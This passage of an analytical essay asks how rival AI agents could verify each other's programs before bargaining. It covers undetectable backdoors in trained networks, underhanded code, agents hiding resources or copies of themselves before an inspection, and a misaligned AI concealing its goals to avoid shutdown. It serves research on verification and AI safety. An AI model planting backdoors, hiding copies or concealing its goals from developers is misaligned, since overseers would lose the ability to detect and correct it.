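B most needs to know which program controls A's resources. A perfect copy of A is little use to B if something else controls A's money and weapons. In the earlier example, the delegate holds the title to the car and can hand over the car by itself, so the buyer does not need to know whether the delegate resembles the seller.

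### From code to action

Even if a counterpart inspects the right program, that program may not control what the agent does. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation describes two robots that play a single Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but unless someone verifies that a program's output causes the button press, a robot could display a program that cooperates and then press the button to defect.

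With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A gets 3 if both robots cooperate and 5 if it secretly rewires its button while B cooperates. Suppose B detects the rewiring with probability d and then defects, which leaves A with 1. Rewiring then gives A an average of 5 − 4d, which is less than 3 if d is above one half, so A does better to leave the button alone. An imperfect check can therefore be enough, but it has to be more reliable when A has more to gain by cheating.

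The agenda suggests that physical zero-knowledge proofs might help. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and physicists have proposed a version to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without exposing its design. A similar proof might show that a robot's wiring was correct on the day of the inspection, but someone would have to guard the wiring until the robot acts.

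A similar gap can exist inside a computer. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that the machine can run. In a famous lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds malicious instructions to the programs it translates, including new versions of itself. Nothing suspicious appears in anyone's source code, so reading all of it would not reveal the attack. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect it with a second, independent compiler:

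1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has not been subverted and always produces the same output from the same input, the two should match. An attacker could escape detection only by subverting both compilers in compatible ways. This method suits rival agents because each can bring its own compiler.

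### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If the program is a trained network, whoever trained it may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change what the network does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test can detect some such backdoors.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a network to decide whether to approve loans. The bank tests the network on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has a key that tells it how to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it. The company could sell these alterations to loan applicants. An agent that trained a network to judge offers might similarly know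 how to disguise a bad one.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes ways a trainer can hide a backdoor in a model. One method works on any classifier, but guarantees secrecy only if the inspector can only submit inputs and see outputs. Without the backdoor's secret key, finding an input that the backdoor affects is as hard as forging a digital signature. Another method hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

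These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, including some that modern cryptography relies on, are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. The method for hiding a backdoor from someone who inspects the weights works only for two simple kinds of training, and the dishonest trainer must control the random numbers. The proofs show that access to every weight is not always enough to find a backdoor, but they do not show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a leading language model.

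Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to some deeper networks. The first layer must be fixed, random and compress the input, and later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer knows a secret change to the input that hardly affects the output, and can use it to find two different inputs that produce almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of telling from the weights whether the trainer planted this backdoor.

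Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest trainer's network therefore looks normal. It is dangerous because of something the trainer knows, and no inspection of the network can show whether the trainer knows it.

The trainer can also use the same secret honestly, to prove that it made the network. It reveals a pair of inputs, and anyone can check the claim by running the network on each. This would help B establish where a model came from, but not whether it is the model that will act.

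Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to a class of language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that method far from practical, partly because even the honest models must contain deliberately scrambled programs. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key could manipulate the network more effectively than the key's owner.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

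*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

One example is a program that adds numbers in clock arithmetic, where totals return to zero after a fixed limit. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The u cancels out. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, and if the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common answer will be wrong at most about 1% of the time. An attacker may have corrupted the answer for x and y in particular, but the user almost never asks the program to add those two numbers.

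The same idea works for predictions if the right answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no decisions, such as those a shallow decision tree could make. The reservation value in the earlier lawsuit example, 100p − 10, is linear in p, the chance of winning. But someone who knows a decision follows such a simple rule could often write down the rule and use it instead of the network. Replies to offers in ordinary language have no known structure of this kind.

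Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt a backdoor. But the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can make larger ones.

### Harmful code that looks innocent

Agents could show each other ordinary code instead of networks, but code can look innocent and still do something malicious. Programmers compete to write such code in the Underhanded C Contest. In 2015, entrants had to write software for a detector that Country A would use to verify that Country B was destroying real nuclear warheads, while secretly letting B pass off fakes.

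In *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson (2016) describes his winning entry, a 66-line program that the organiser called simple and readable. According to *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), the trick was to make different parts of the program use different memory sizes for the same type of number, so the program misread its data and every second value became zero.

The contest rewards flaws that could pass for honest mistakes. If B finds such a flaw while bargaining with A, it may not be able to show that A put it there deliberately. But punishing every mistake would make honest agents reluctant to share their code.

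The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the contest that year, explains in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that arms controllers had no agreed standards at the time for writing or reviewing such software.

Real attackers use similar tricks. In 2003 someone tried to insert a flaw into the Linux kernel by typing "=", which changes a value, instead of "==", which compares two values. One programmer wrote a Python example that used "//", which starts a comment in many other languages but not in Python. Wheeler opened it in an editor that colours code by function and missed the slight difference in colour.

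He was nevertheless fairly optimistic, because many entries in such contests exploit the same few mistakes. In the entries he studied most closely, a few simple countermeasures greatly reduced the risk. The designers of Solidity, a language for automatic contracts, used the results of one contest to improve their tools.

### Whether readable designs leave less room

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies how the kind of program affects what an attacker can hide. In its game, an attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no. One input is then picked at random as the trigger, and the attacker changes the function's answer to it while altering at most a small share ε of all answers. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

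A defender with unlimited computing power can learn from a few random examples what the function's answer should be, and compare that with the answer it gives. The examples are unlikely to include altered answers if ε is small. The chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of answers. With a VC dimension of 100 and one altered answer in a million, the defender would fail about once in 10,000 attempts, up to a constant factor.

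With realistic computing power, the defender can still win if the functions are easy to learn from examples, but not if they can be arbitrary programs of moderate size. For decision trees, if all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input as quickly as the tree can process it.

A tree needs many questions to single out a rare input if each question splits the inputs evenly. The longest path in the drone trees described earlier has 15 questions, so its answer would cover one input in 32,768. A trigger could not be much rarer than that, and 100,000 random tests would have about a 95% chance of finding it. Real questions need not split inputs evenly, and a question such as "Is the offer exactly £7,314.26?" isolates a very rare case immediately, but it would look odd to anyone reading the tree.

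These guarantees depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues point out that hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. A dishonest negotiator would choose its own, so the results are encouraging but do not show that a counterpart would be safe.

Designs that are only partly readable leave more room to hide things. Steerling's concept module makes the last step before each word readable, but the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe is in the first layer of a network. The weight-sparse networks expose much more of the computation, but their developers trained them honestly, and nobody yet knows how well inspectors would do against a trainer who wanted to hide something. For now, only simple trees and short programs clearly limit what an agent can hide, and even a short program can hide something, as Åkesson's 66 lines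 show.

### What the agent did beforehand

An agent that expects an inspection can prepare for it. It could hide money under another name, pay someone to attack if the deal goes badly, or leave a copy of itself on a distant server. If it then erased its memory of these preparations, it could pass even a perfect inspection of its code and memory, because neither would contain any record of them.

B would have to search for the preparations themselves, with no obvious point at which to stop. It might find some by comparing A's known income with its current holdings, or by checking what A's hardware has been doing. B can never prove that there is no hidden copy. At best, it can make one hard to maintain, for example by monitoring every computer powerful enough to run it, which is easier when such computers are rare and use a lot of electricity.

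### What joint construction settles

In an online debate, one sceptic argued that agents will find it harder to prove their values to each other as they become more advanced, because any agent able to produce a convincing proof could also fake one. The sceptic had once claimed that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war.

Another participant replied that the agents could avoid having to prove anything about themselves. They could build a joint successor, A′, much as Dai proposed, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut down. They could also arrange the process so that if one side departed from it, the other would benefit.

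Suppose A and B each have 100 to transfer and take turns handing over n equal instalments. If one stops, the other has handed over at most one extra instalment of 100/n. If A′ gives each side an extra benefit of 10 only once both have finished, an agent that stops early gains at most 100/n and forfeits 10. With more than ten instalments, each agent therefore does better by finishing, whatever it values. This works only if the agents can divide their resources into small instalments and verify each transfer.

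The sceptic objected that one agent might not shut down when the other did. This would matter little if that agent had already handed over everything, since it would have nothing left to fight with. In the sceptic's business experience, almost every deal had involved some new form of cheating, and the sceptic worried most about deals where none was visible.

Joint construction largely solves the problem of checking that an inspected program is a true copy of the agent. A′ does not have to be a copy of either agent, and both know what it contains because they watched each other build it. Since A′ also receives the resources, neither agent has to check whether some other program controls those resources.

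The agents still have to make sure that the hardware runs A′ correctly. They could build ten identical machines, choose one at random to run A′ and take the other nine apart. If taking a machine apart reveals any tampering, A can succeed only by tampering with a single machine, which has a one in ten chance of being chosen. This does not help with a flaw in the code, because all ten machines run the same code.

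If A′ contains a trained network, watching the training can provide assurance that inspecting the finished weights cannot. The 2022 method for hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights and its extension to deeper networks both rely on the trainer secretly controlling the random numbers used in training. A and B could draw those numbers together, much as Benja's players ran a fair lottery, and each could then repeat the training to check that it produces the same weights. Goldwasser and colleagues include jointly drawn random numbers among their possible remedies, but they warn that verification becomes much harder when one party also supplies the expertise, because that party might recommend data or a training method with a flaw that only it knows about.

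Underhanded code is a similar danger. Watching a programmer type 66 lines does not reveal a trick that careful readers would miss. The agents could write separate versions from the same specification and compare how the versions behave, but neither could be sure that the comparison would include the one situation that triggers the trick.

Joint construction gives B the least assurance about what happened before construction began. Suppose B knows only that A has between 80 and 100 units of resources. If A has 100 and transfers 80, A′ receives the same amount as it would from an honest A that had only 80. A′ can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't punish A for holding back 20. A's strength is again private information, which is one of Fearon's causes of war.

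A may still lose by hiding resources. If each side's share of A′ is proportional to its contribution and B transfers 100, A's share falls from 50% to about 44% when it withholds 20 of its 100. An open attack would also be unattractive, because the hidden 20 would face a merged agent with 180. The danger is greater if a small reserve could do a lot of damage or grow unnoticed.

### When one side is much more capable

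B may be much less capable than A. B can use locks, seals and measuring instruments to establish which program controls a machine, and these do not have to be as sophisticated as A. But A may know ways around them that B has never considered. A trusted third party whose abilities are closer to A's would help.

Even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot tell whether a trainer planted the kind of backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, so greater ability may not help. A weak agent that trained a network could therefore plant one without a much stronger agent noticing. An inspector's skill matters far more with underhanded code. Many winners of a cryptography contest used weaknesses so technical that, in Wheeler's view, only specialists in the field could review such code properly.

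A less capable B can refuse any code it finds hard to follow. Wheeler notes that reviewers can treat difficulty by itself as a reason not to trust a program. But A′ could then be no more complicated than B can understand, which may waste most of A's abilities. B could also still be fooled by tricks in code that seems easy to follow.

The difference in ability matters most for what is outside the program. A strong agent may be able to trace everything a weak one owns, while the weak one is unlikely to find the strong one's hidden copies. If both transfer everything to A′, the weaker agent takes the larger risk. It may do better to trade individual assets through simple delegates, even if this means giving up most of the gains from a merger.

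## Whether agents would choose legibility when conflict threatens

Even if B could prove everything about itself and A would believe the proof, B might refuse to give it. In the dispute over a prize of 100, suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is strong. A stops making low offers when that chance is above two-thirds, so it offers 50, which B accepts without a fight whether it is strong or weak. A strong B would also get 50 if A could read it, but a weak B would get only 10, which is 40 less than it gets by staying illegible.

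A weak B can keep that 40 only if A does not take its refusal as a sign of weakness.

### What silence reveals

In this case A learns nothing from a refusal, because a strong B gets 50 either way and has no reason to agree to an inspection. A very small reward changes this. Suppose A commits to giving 51 to any B that proves it is strong. Every strong B now agrees to an inspection, so A knows that any B that refuses is weak, and offers it 10. A's average rises from 50 to 57.2. A could give strong agents up to 10 extra before the arrangement stopped being worthwhile.

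If B makes the final offer, A does not need to reward B for disclosing its strength. B can demand as much as it likes, provided A is no worse off than if it fought. If B stays silent and A does not know its type, A expects 38 from a fight, so B can keep 62. If B proves it is strong, it can keep 70. Strong Bs therefore disclose, so A infers that a silent B is weak, and a weak B that stays silent can keep only 30.

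Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and it holds for any number of types. Suppose five sellers have goods worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each can prove what its goods are worth. Buyers pay each silent seller the average value of all the silent sellers' goods. If everyone is silent, the price is 30, so the sellers with goods worth 40 and 50 do better to provide proof. That lowers the price for silent sellers to 20, and the seller with goods worth 30 comes forward. The price falls to 15, and the seller with goods worth 20 follows. Only the seller with the worst goods is left, so buyers can infer from its silence that its goods are worth 10.

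If agents were in this position, a weak agent's wish to stay opaque would not matter much. The strongest agents would make themselves legible, and the others would have to follow or accept the worst terms. Miller and his co-authors use the same reasoning in their example of the truth-telling spell.

DiGiovanni and Clifton review the conditions for unraveling in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of their paper on disclosure. Hagenbach and colleagues proved in 2014 that unraveling is guaranteed if there is no cycle of types in which each wants to pass for the next. In the dispute over a prize of 100, only the weak B wants to pass for the other type, so there is no such cycle. If a strong B sometimes wanted to look weak, perhaps to lure A into an attack, silence could come from either type.

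### When some agents have no way to prove their strength

Unraveling also depends on A knowing that B could have disclosed its strength. This is a poor assumption about today's AI agents, because a trained network may be unable to prove its strength even if its owner wants it to.

Suppose that 80% of Bs are strong, and that only some of the strong ones can prove it and collect a small reward for doing so. A offers 50 to silent agents as long as more than two thirds of them are strong, which holds while fewer than half of the strong agents can provide proof. Below that threshold, a weak agent loses nothing by staying silent.

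Once more than half of the strong agents can prove their strength, A offers silent agents only 10. The strong agents that can't prove it reject this offer and fight. If three quarters of strong agents can provide proof, the remaining quarter, who make up 20% of all Bs, fight A. Before any agent was legible, A offered 50 to everyone and nobody fought. The spread of legible designs could therefore cause fights for agents that don't yet have one.

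A strong agent may also be able to disclose its strength but decide that doing so costs too much. When B makes the final offer, proof of strength is worth 8 to it, so it will stay silent if a legible design costs more than that.

### Secrets that come out with the proof

An inspection thorough enough to establish B's strength may also expose a flaw that A could exploit. Suppose that exploiting it would cut a strong B's chance of winning from 60% to 45%. B would then expect 45 from a fight, minus the cost of 10, so its reservation value would fall from 50 to 35, and A would offer 35.

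A strong B that stays opaque gets 50, whether it accepts an offer or fights, so it refuses inspection. A can then no longer conclude that a B that refuses is weak. When 80% of Bs are strong, this does no harm, because A offers them all 50. When only half are strong, A offers 10 and the strong ones fight. Inspection would have prevented those fights, but strong Bs prefer fighting to being inspected.

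DiGiovanni and Clifton work through a similar case with two countries on the verge of war. One country has a weak point in one of two places. The other would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it will not guess. Inspectors who assess the first country's army would also find out where the weak point is. If that country is strong, it would rather go to war than let them in.

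If the country could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, unraveling would work again. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that this may be impossible for an agent that has to share all the parameters of a neural network without cleanly separated modules. Leskelä doubts whether an effective agent's reasoning divides into parts. If it doesn't, the agent must show everything or nothing, and an agent with a serious flaw will often choose to show nothing.

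Even an agent that can choose which facts to reveal may have reasons to stay silent. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village lies at the foot of a mountain and its warriors camp somewhere on the slopes, with the toughest warriors at the highest camps. An attacker wants its paratroopers to land as close to the camp as possible, while the village wants them to land far from its houses. The village gains by revealing a high camp but keeps quiet about a low one, because the attacker then aims for the average of the possible hidden camps, which is further up. With the numbers DiGiovanni and Clifton chose, the village would reveal about 38% of the possible camps, and the attacker would fight in all the other cases.

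### Disclosing on condition

A strong B with a flaw would accept inspection if A first committed itself on how it would use what it found. This is conditional disclosure, and DiGiovanni and Clifton built a general theory of it. In their game, each player has a type, which is everything it privately knows about itself. The game proceeds as follows:

1. Each player learns its own type.
2. All players submit a commitment device at the same time. A device can recognise the other players' devices.
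3. Each device decides which of the other players to disclose its player's type to.
4. Each device chooses its player's move, using what the others have disclosed and a random signal that everyone can see.

The theory assumes that a disclosure is always true, that the devices bind the players who submit them, and that the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. Each player must at least be able to choose between revealing its exact type and revealing nothing.

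DiGiovanni and Clifton then prove which payoffs the players can reach in equilibrium. Let xⱼ(t) be what player j expects from a deal when its type is t. Let wⱼ(t) be the most it could expect if the other players cooperated to hold it down and told it nothing about themselves. A deal is available in equilibrium exactly when the players are able to carry it out and

xⱼ(t) ≥ wⱼ(t)

for every player and every type. This closely resembles the condition that Benja and cousin_it found for players who can merge or read code. The difference is that the player being punished does not know the other players' types.

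DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such a deal is available by giving every player a device with the same rule. If all the other devices follow this rule, the device discloses its player's type and carries out the deal. If one player has submitted something else, the remaining devices share information among themselves, disclose nothing to that player and punish it. That player gets no more than wⱼ(t), whatever it submitted, so it had no reason to depart from the rule. Each device checks which device the other player submitted rather than what it will do, which avoids an endless regress where each waits to see whether the other will disclose.

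In 2013 Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem for players who cannot disclose anything verifiably. They can reach only deals in which no type of player would gain by posing as another. They cannot reach a deal that gives a strong B 50 and a weak B 10, because the weak B would claim to be strong. Verified disclosure makes this deal possible because a weak B cannot prove strength it does not have.

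In the dispute over a prize of 100, A could commit to paying 50 to any B that proves to be strong, whatever else the inspection reveals, and 10 to a weak B. B's device discloses only if A has made this commitment. Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's terms, A instead pays B a share of the prize equal to B's chance of winning, so a strong B gets 60 and a weak B gets 20. The table compares the results when strong and weak Bs are equally likely.

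| | Strong B gets | Weak B gets | A gets on average | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes no commitment, so strong B refuses inspection | 50 (by fighting) | 10 | 60 | one half |
| A commits to pay 50 or 10 | 50 | 10 | 70 | none |
| A commits to pay 60 or 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | none |

Both commitments prevent the fight. The theorem allows many other deals, as long as a strong B gets at least 50, a weak B gets at least 10 and A averages at least 50, which is what A would get if B always fought. It does not determine which of these deals the agents will choose, so they could still fail to agree on one.

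A would also have a strong incentive to break the commitment. After seeing the flaw, A could offer 35 instead of 50 and save 15. If the same dispute arises in every period and B cannot repair the flaw, A could save 15 each time. With δ at 0.9, those savings are worth 150 today. A deposit would therefore have to exceed 150, which is more than the disputed prize, to make A keep its word, even if B could always detect a breach.

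Conditional disclosure can also reduce waste in a contest where nobody has a flaw to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton use an auction in which two firms each pay their bid whether they win or lose. Each firm privately values the prize at an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. In one equilibrium neither firm discloses its value, and a firm that values the prize at 0.6 bids 0.18 and expects a profit of 0.18. If both firms instead commit to disclosing their values, so that the firm with the higher value wins with a token bid, the same firm expects nearly 0.36. The disclosure must be verified, because otherwise each firm would overstate its value.

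### Programs and sealed boxes

A device that cooperates only with an agreed device is as brittle as Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that bases its action on what its counterpart would do.

DiGiovanni and Clifton started from Caspar Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability ε it cooperates, and otherwise it simulates its counterpart and copies the resulting move. Without the first rule, two such programs would simulate each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program applies the same idea to disclosure and to the deal. It hides from each simulated program how many layers of simulation surround it, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could behave well there and cheat in the real game.

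The first rule makes the program slightly exploitable. A cheat can gain at most

u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff in the game. With u at 100 and ε at 1%, that is about 2. But two copies of the program stop simulating each other only when a shared random signal tells them to stop at two successive levels, which at this ε would take about 10,000 levels on average. Reducing ε to 0.1% lowers the possible gain to 0.2 but raises the average to about a million levels. The designers must therefore accept some cheating or use a lot of computation.

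A counterpart that reads the program may also learn the secrets in it before the program has checked any condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules and sharing only the strategy, but this again requires an agent in which the two can be cleanly separated. They also suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other completely but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only what the commitment devices have decided. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

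*Agenda*, an essay on trade between people and AI systems with different goals, proposes a similar "negotiation box". Each side sends a delegate it trusts, the delegates try to agree on terms, and the two sides then destroy the box and wipe the delegates' memories. In one example, an AI thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world and proposes an 80–20 split instead of trying. The developers reveal defences it did not know about, which lower its real chance to 5%, and the split changes accordingly. Neither side could safely share this information without such protection. For example, a developer who learned the AI's plan could block it and give the AI nothing in return.

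*Agenda* acknowledges that the terms themselves can reveal secrets. Suppose some strong Bs have a flaw. If the delegates always agree on 50 for a strong B, A learns from the result that B is strong but not whether it has the flaw. If they instead agree on 35 for a strong B with the flaw, A can infer the flaw from the number, although A may still not know how to exploit it. A box therefore fully protects a secret only if the terms do not depend on that secret, and delegates that follow this rule will sometimes have to ignore relevant information.

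An agent must also believe that the box is genuine. Developers could build a fake one to trick a misaligned AI into revealing itself, and *Agenda* argues that hiding is currently such an AI's best option. The paper recommends that developers publicly promise never to set this trap and build a record of keeping that promise. This might help with minor disagreements. But an AI that expects developers to shut it down if they learn its goals would risk shutdown by trusting their record, and a record from minor cases is weak evidence of how they would behave in a serious one.

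### Why states refuse inspectors

States have long faced the same choice, because inspectors who check for forbidden weapons can also collect other military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many agreements that would have left both sides better off. They combine a mathematical model with case studies based on government records and other histories.

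In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may inspect it. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and inspection reveals an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Let S be the total value that a deal saves, and G what the first state would gain from new weapons compared with being caught and punished. The deal can deter cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

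If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, S is 30, G is 100 and k is 2, inspection has to catch at least 49% of attempts. But the more thorough the inspection, the more the inspecting state learns about how to win a war. Beyond some level of inspection, the state would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. If that level is below 49%, no amount of inspection makes a deal possible.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection exposed nothing useful in a war, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. So deals fail in their model because the inspecting state cannot promise not to exploit what it sees. A makes this promise in DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution.

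Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them after sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors would have had to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved these sensitive places, and in captured recordings Saddam's officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

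Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons programmes to hide. They reasoned as A does when it concludes that a silent B is weak, but Iraq had another reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is a strong claim, because the war had several possible causes, but the pattern of obstruction supports their account of why Iraq refused.

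Between the two world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships, which took years to build in the open. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection because it had let its stocks of war material run down, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want to reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying on a British guarantee against German attack and might have stopped believing in it if inspectors had revealed the shortages. Like the weak B, Britain gained from being thought strong.

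The negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles allow a closer comparison, because the same two sides first failed to agree on inspections and then succeeded. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either. The two sides later settled on much narrower inspections and signed the treaty in 1987. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a forbidden type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

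The narrower inspections probably helped, but Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly trying to avoid embarrassment rather than protect military secrets. The case therefore does not show how much the sensor and the other limits achieved by themselves. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods and weapons, so the cases show that the problem is widespread but not how often it is decisive. They calculate that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

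Better technology may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that satellites and AI can make it easier both to check an agreement and to gather intelligence under cover of checking it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to a possible US-China agreement to declare large AI training runs. Even short automatic reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its equipment is. The other side could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better systems.

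Daley recommends channels that let the inspected side check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. He cites a method that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven against a hostile state. He also expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, and the other side then doubts its compliance and demands more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

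### Keeping a rival guessing

Agents may also create secrets, whereas B has so far started with one and decided whether to reveal it. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study two states that begin with no private information and invest in their armies before they bargain. They find that, in a large class of models, each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

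A simple version of the dispute over a prize of 100 shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone knows that B starts out weak, but B can pay 10 to become strong without A seeing. If A expected B always to pay, A would offer 50, and B could save the 10 by staying weak. If A expected B never to pay, A would offer 10, and B would do better to become strong and fight. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. B becomes strong two thirds of the time, and A offers 50 three quarters of the time and 10 otherwise. They fight when B is strong and A offers 10, which happens one time in six.

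Letting A watch would end the fights, but B would then have to pay for strength every time to get an offer of 50. The extra spending on weapons would offset the avoided losses from fighting, so neither side would gain. B ends up with 40 on average and A with 50, whether or not A can watch. B therefore has no reason to pay anything for a legible design.

Iraq may have resisted inspections partly to keep its enemies uncertain about its weapons. Investigations after the 2003 invasion concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran and enemies at home to think he might still have forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation and attribute his resistance to the fear of being overthrown. The two motives call for different remedies. A sealed inspection that reported only whether Iraq had the weapons would have protected Saddam's personal security, but it would not have helped if he wanted outsiders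 to remain unsure whether he had them.

### How AI agents differ from states

The comparison between agents and states is strongest where one inspection reveals many things. Searching a palace for weapons records can also expose a ruler's security arrangements, and examining a network's weights to measure its strength can also expose its flaws. An agent that refuses inspection to hide its flaws could therefore be misjudged, as Iraq was.

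Inspection may be riskier for agents than for states. A weapons inspector visits a site for a limited time and sees what is there. A counterpart with a copy of an agent can run it millions of times to look for inputs that make it fail, and may find flaws the agent did not know about. An agent that does not know what its counterpart will find cannot estimate how much disclosure would harm it. Many agents may also run on the same model, so one that accepts inspection could expose a flaw in all the others.

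Agents also have options that states lack. Two agents can send copies of themselves into a box and delete the copies afterwards, whereas nobody can erase a human inspector's memory after a visit. Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could use a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state has kept the agreement, but each state has to trust that party not to favour the other. A box that the two agents built together would reduce this problem if they could verify the hardware. Some software flaws can also be repaired quickly. If B can fix a flaw before A can exploit it, B loses little by revealing it, whereas Britain could not have refilled its stocks of war material as quickly.

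Agents will also often be able to choose whom they deal with, whereas states cannot replace a hostile neighbour with a more open one. A buyer who cannot read one seller's agent can go to another seller, so an agent that refuses inspection loses business even if the refusal is no evidence about its quality. Competition for customers may therefore push agents towards legibility in ordinary trade, where a flaw does them little harm and the other side can walk away. The pressure is weaker in a dispute that neither side can leave, and the flaws an inspector might find there are more dangerous. An agent could sensibly let its customers read the program that sets its prices while hiding from its rivals how it would respond to an attack.

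## Who gains and who loses when agents can read each other

An agent will sometimes want its rivals to read how it would respond to them, because a threat works only if the target believes it. A program that can prove an agent will keep its promises can also prove that the agent will carry out its threats.

### Threats that become worth making

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it helps extortion as well as cooperation. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's data until the victim pays. If the criminals could prove that they will restore the data after payment, the victim would welcome the proof, but the crime would become more profitable.

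Suppose A demands 40 from B and threatens damage that would cost B 60 and A 20. If B refuses, A would only lose 20 by carrying out the threat. B can work this out and would ignore the threat, so A has no reason to make it.

Suppose A delegates the bargaining to a program that B can read, and the program will do 60 in damage to B unless B pays 40. B loses less by paying, so it pays. Even if B has some doubts about the program, it still pays as long as it thinks the chance of damage is above two thirds.

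Some Bs will refuse anyway, perhaps because they have a policy of never paying, like governments that won't negotiate with terrorists, or because they misread the program. If a quarter of Bs refuse, A still gains 25 on average from the threat, so it threatens every B it meets. The two sides lose a combined 80 with each refusal, or 20 per encounter on average, whereas they lost nothing when nobody believed A.

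A threat is most believable when nobody can call it off, which gives an agent's owner a reason to keep people out of the decision. Keeping them out is dangerous if the agent makes a mistake, though people may not correct it even when they can. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, during the Iraq war, and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it.

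### How a little more legibility can do harm

Perfect disclosure and commitment might remove the conflicts that come from private information and broken promises. But Clifton and colleagues argue that a small improvement in either could increase total losses, for instance by leading agents to commit to threats more often. Clifton cites internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk in support but gives no details, so outsiders cannot judge how common the effect is.

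Better disclosure might do harm in the example. A profits from threatening every B only if fewer than two thirds of them refuse. If 70% would refuse, A would lose 2 on average by threatening them all, so it leaves them alone. Then A acquires a tool that inspects a B and predicts whether it will pay, and A threatens only the Bs predicted to pay.

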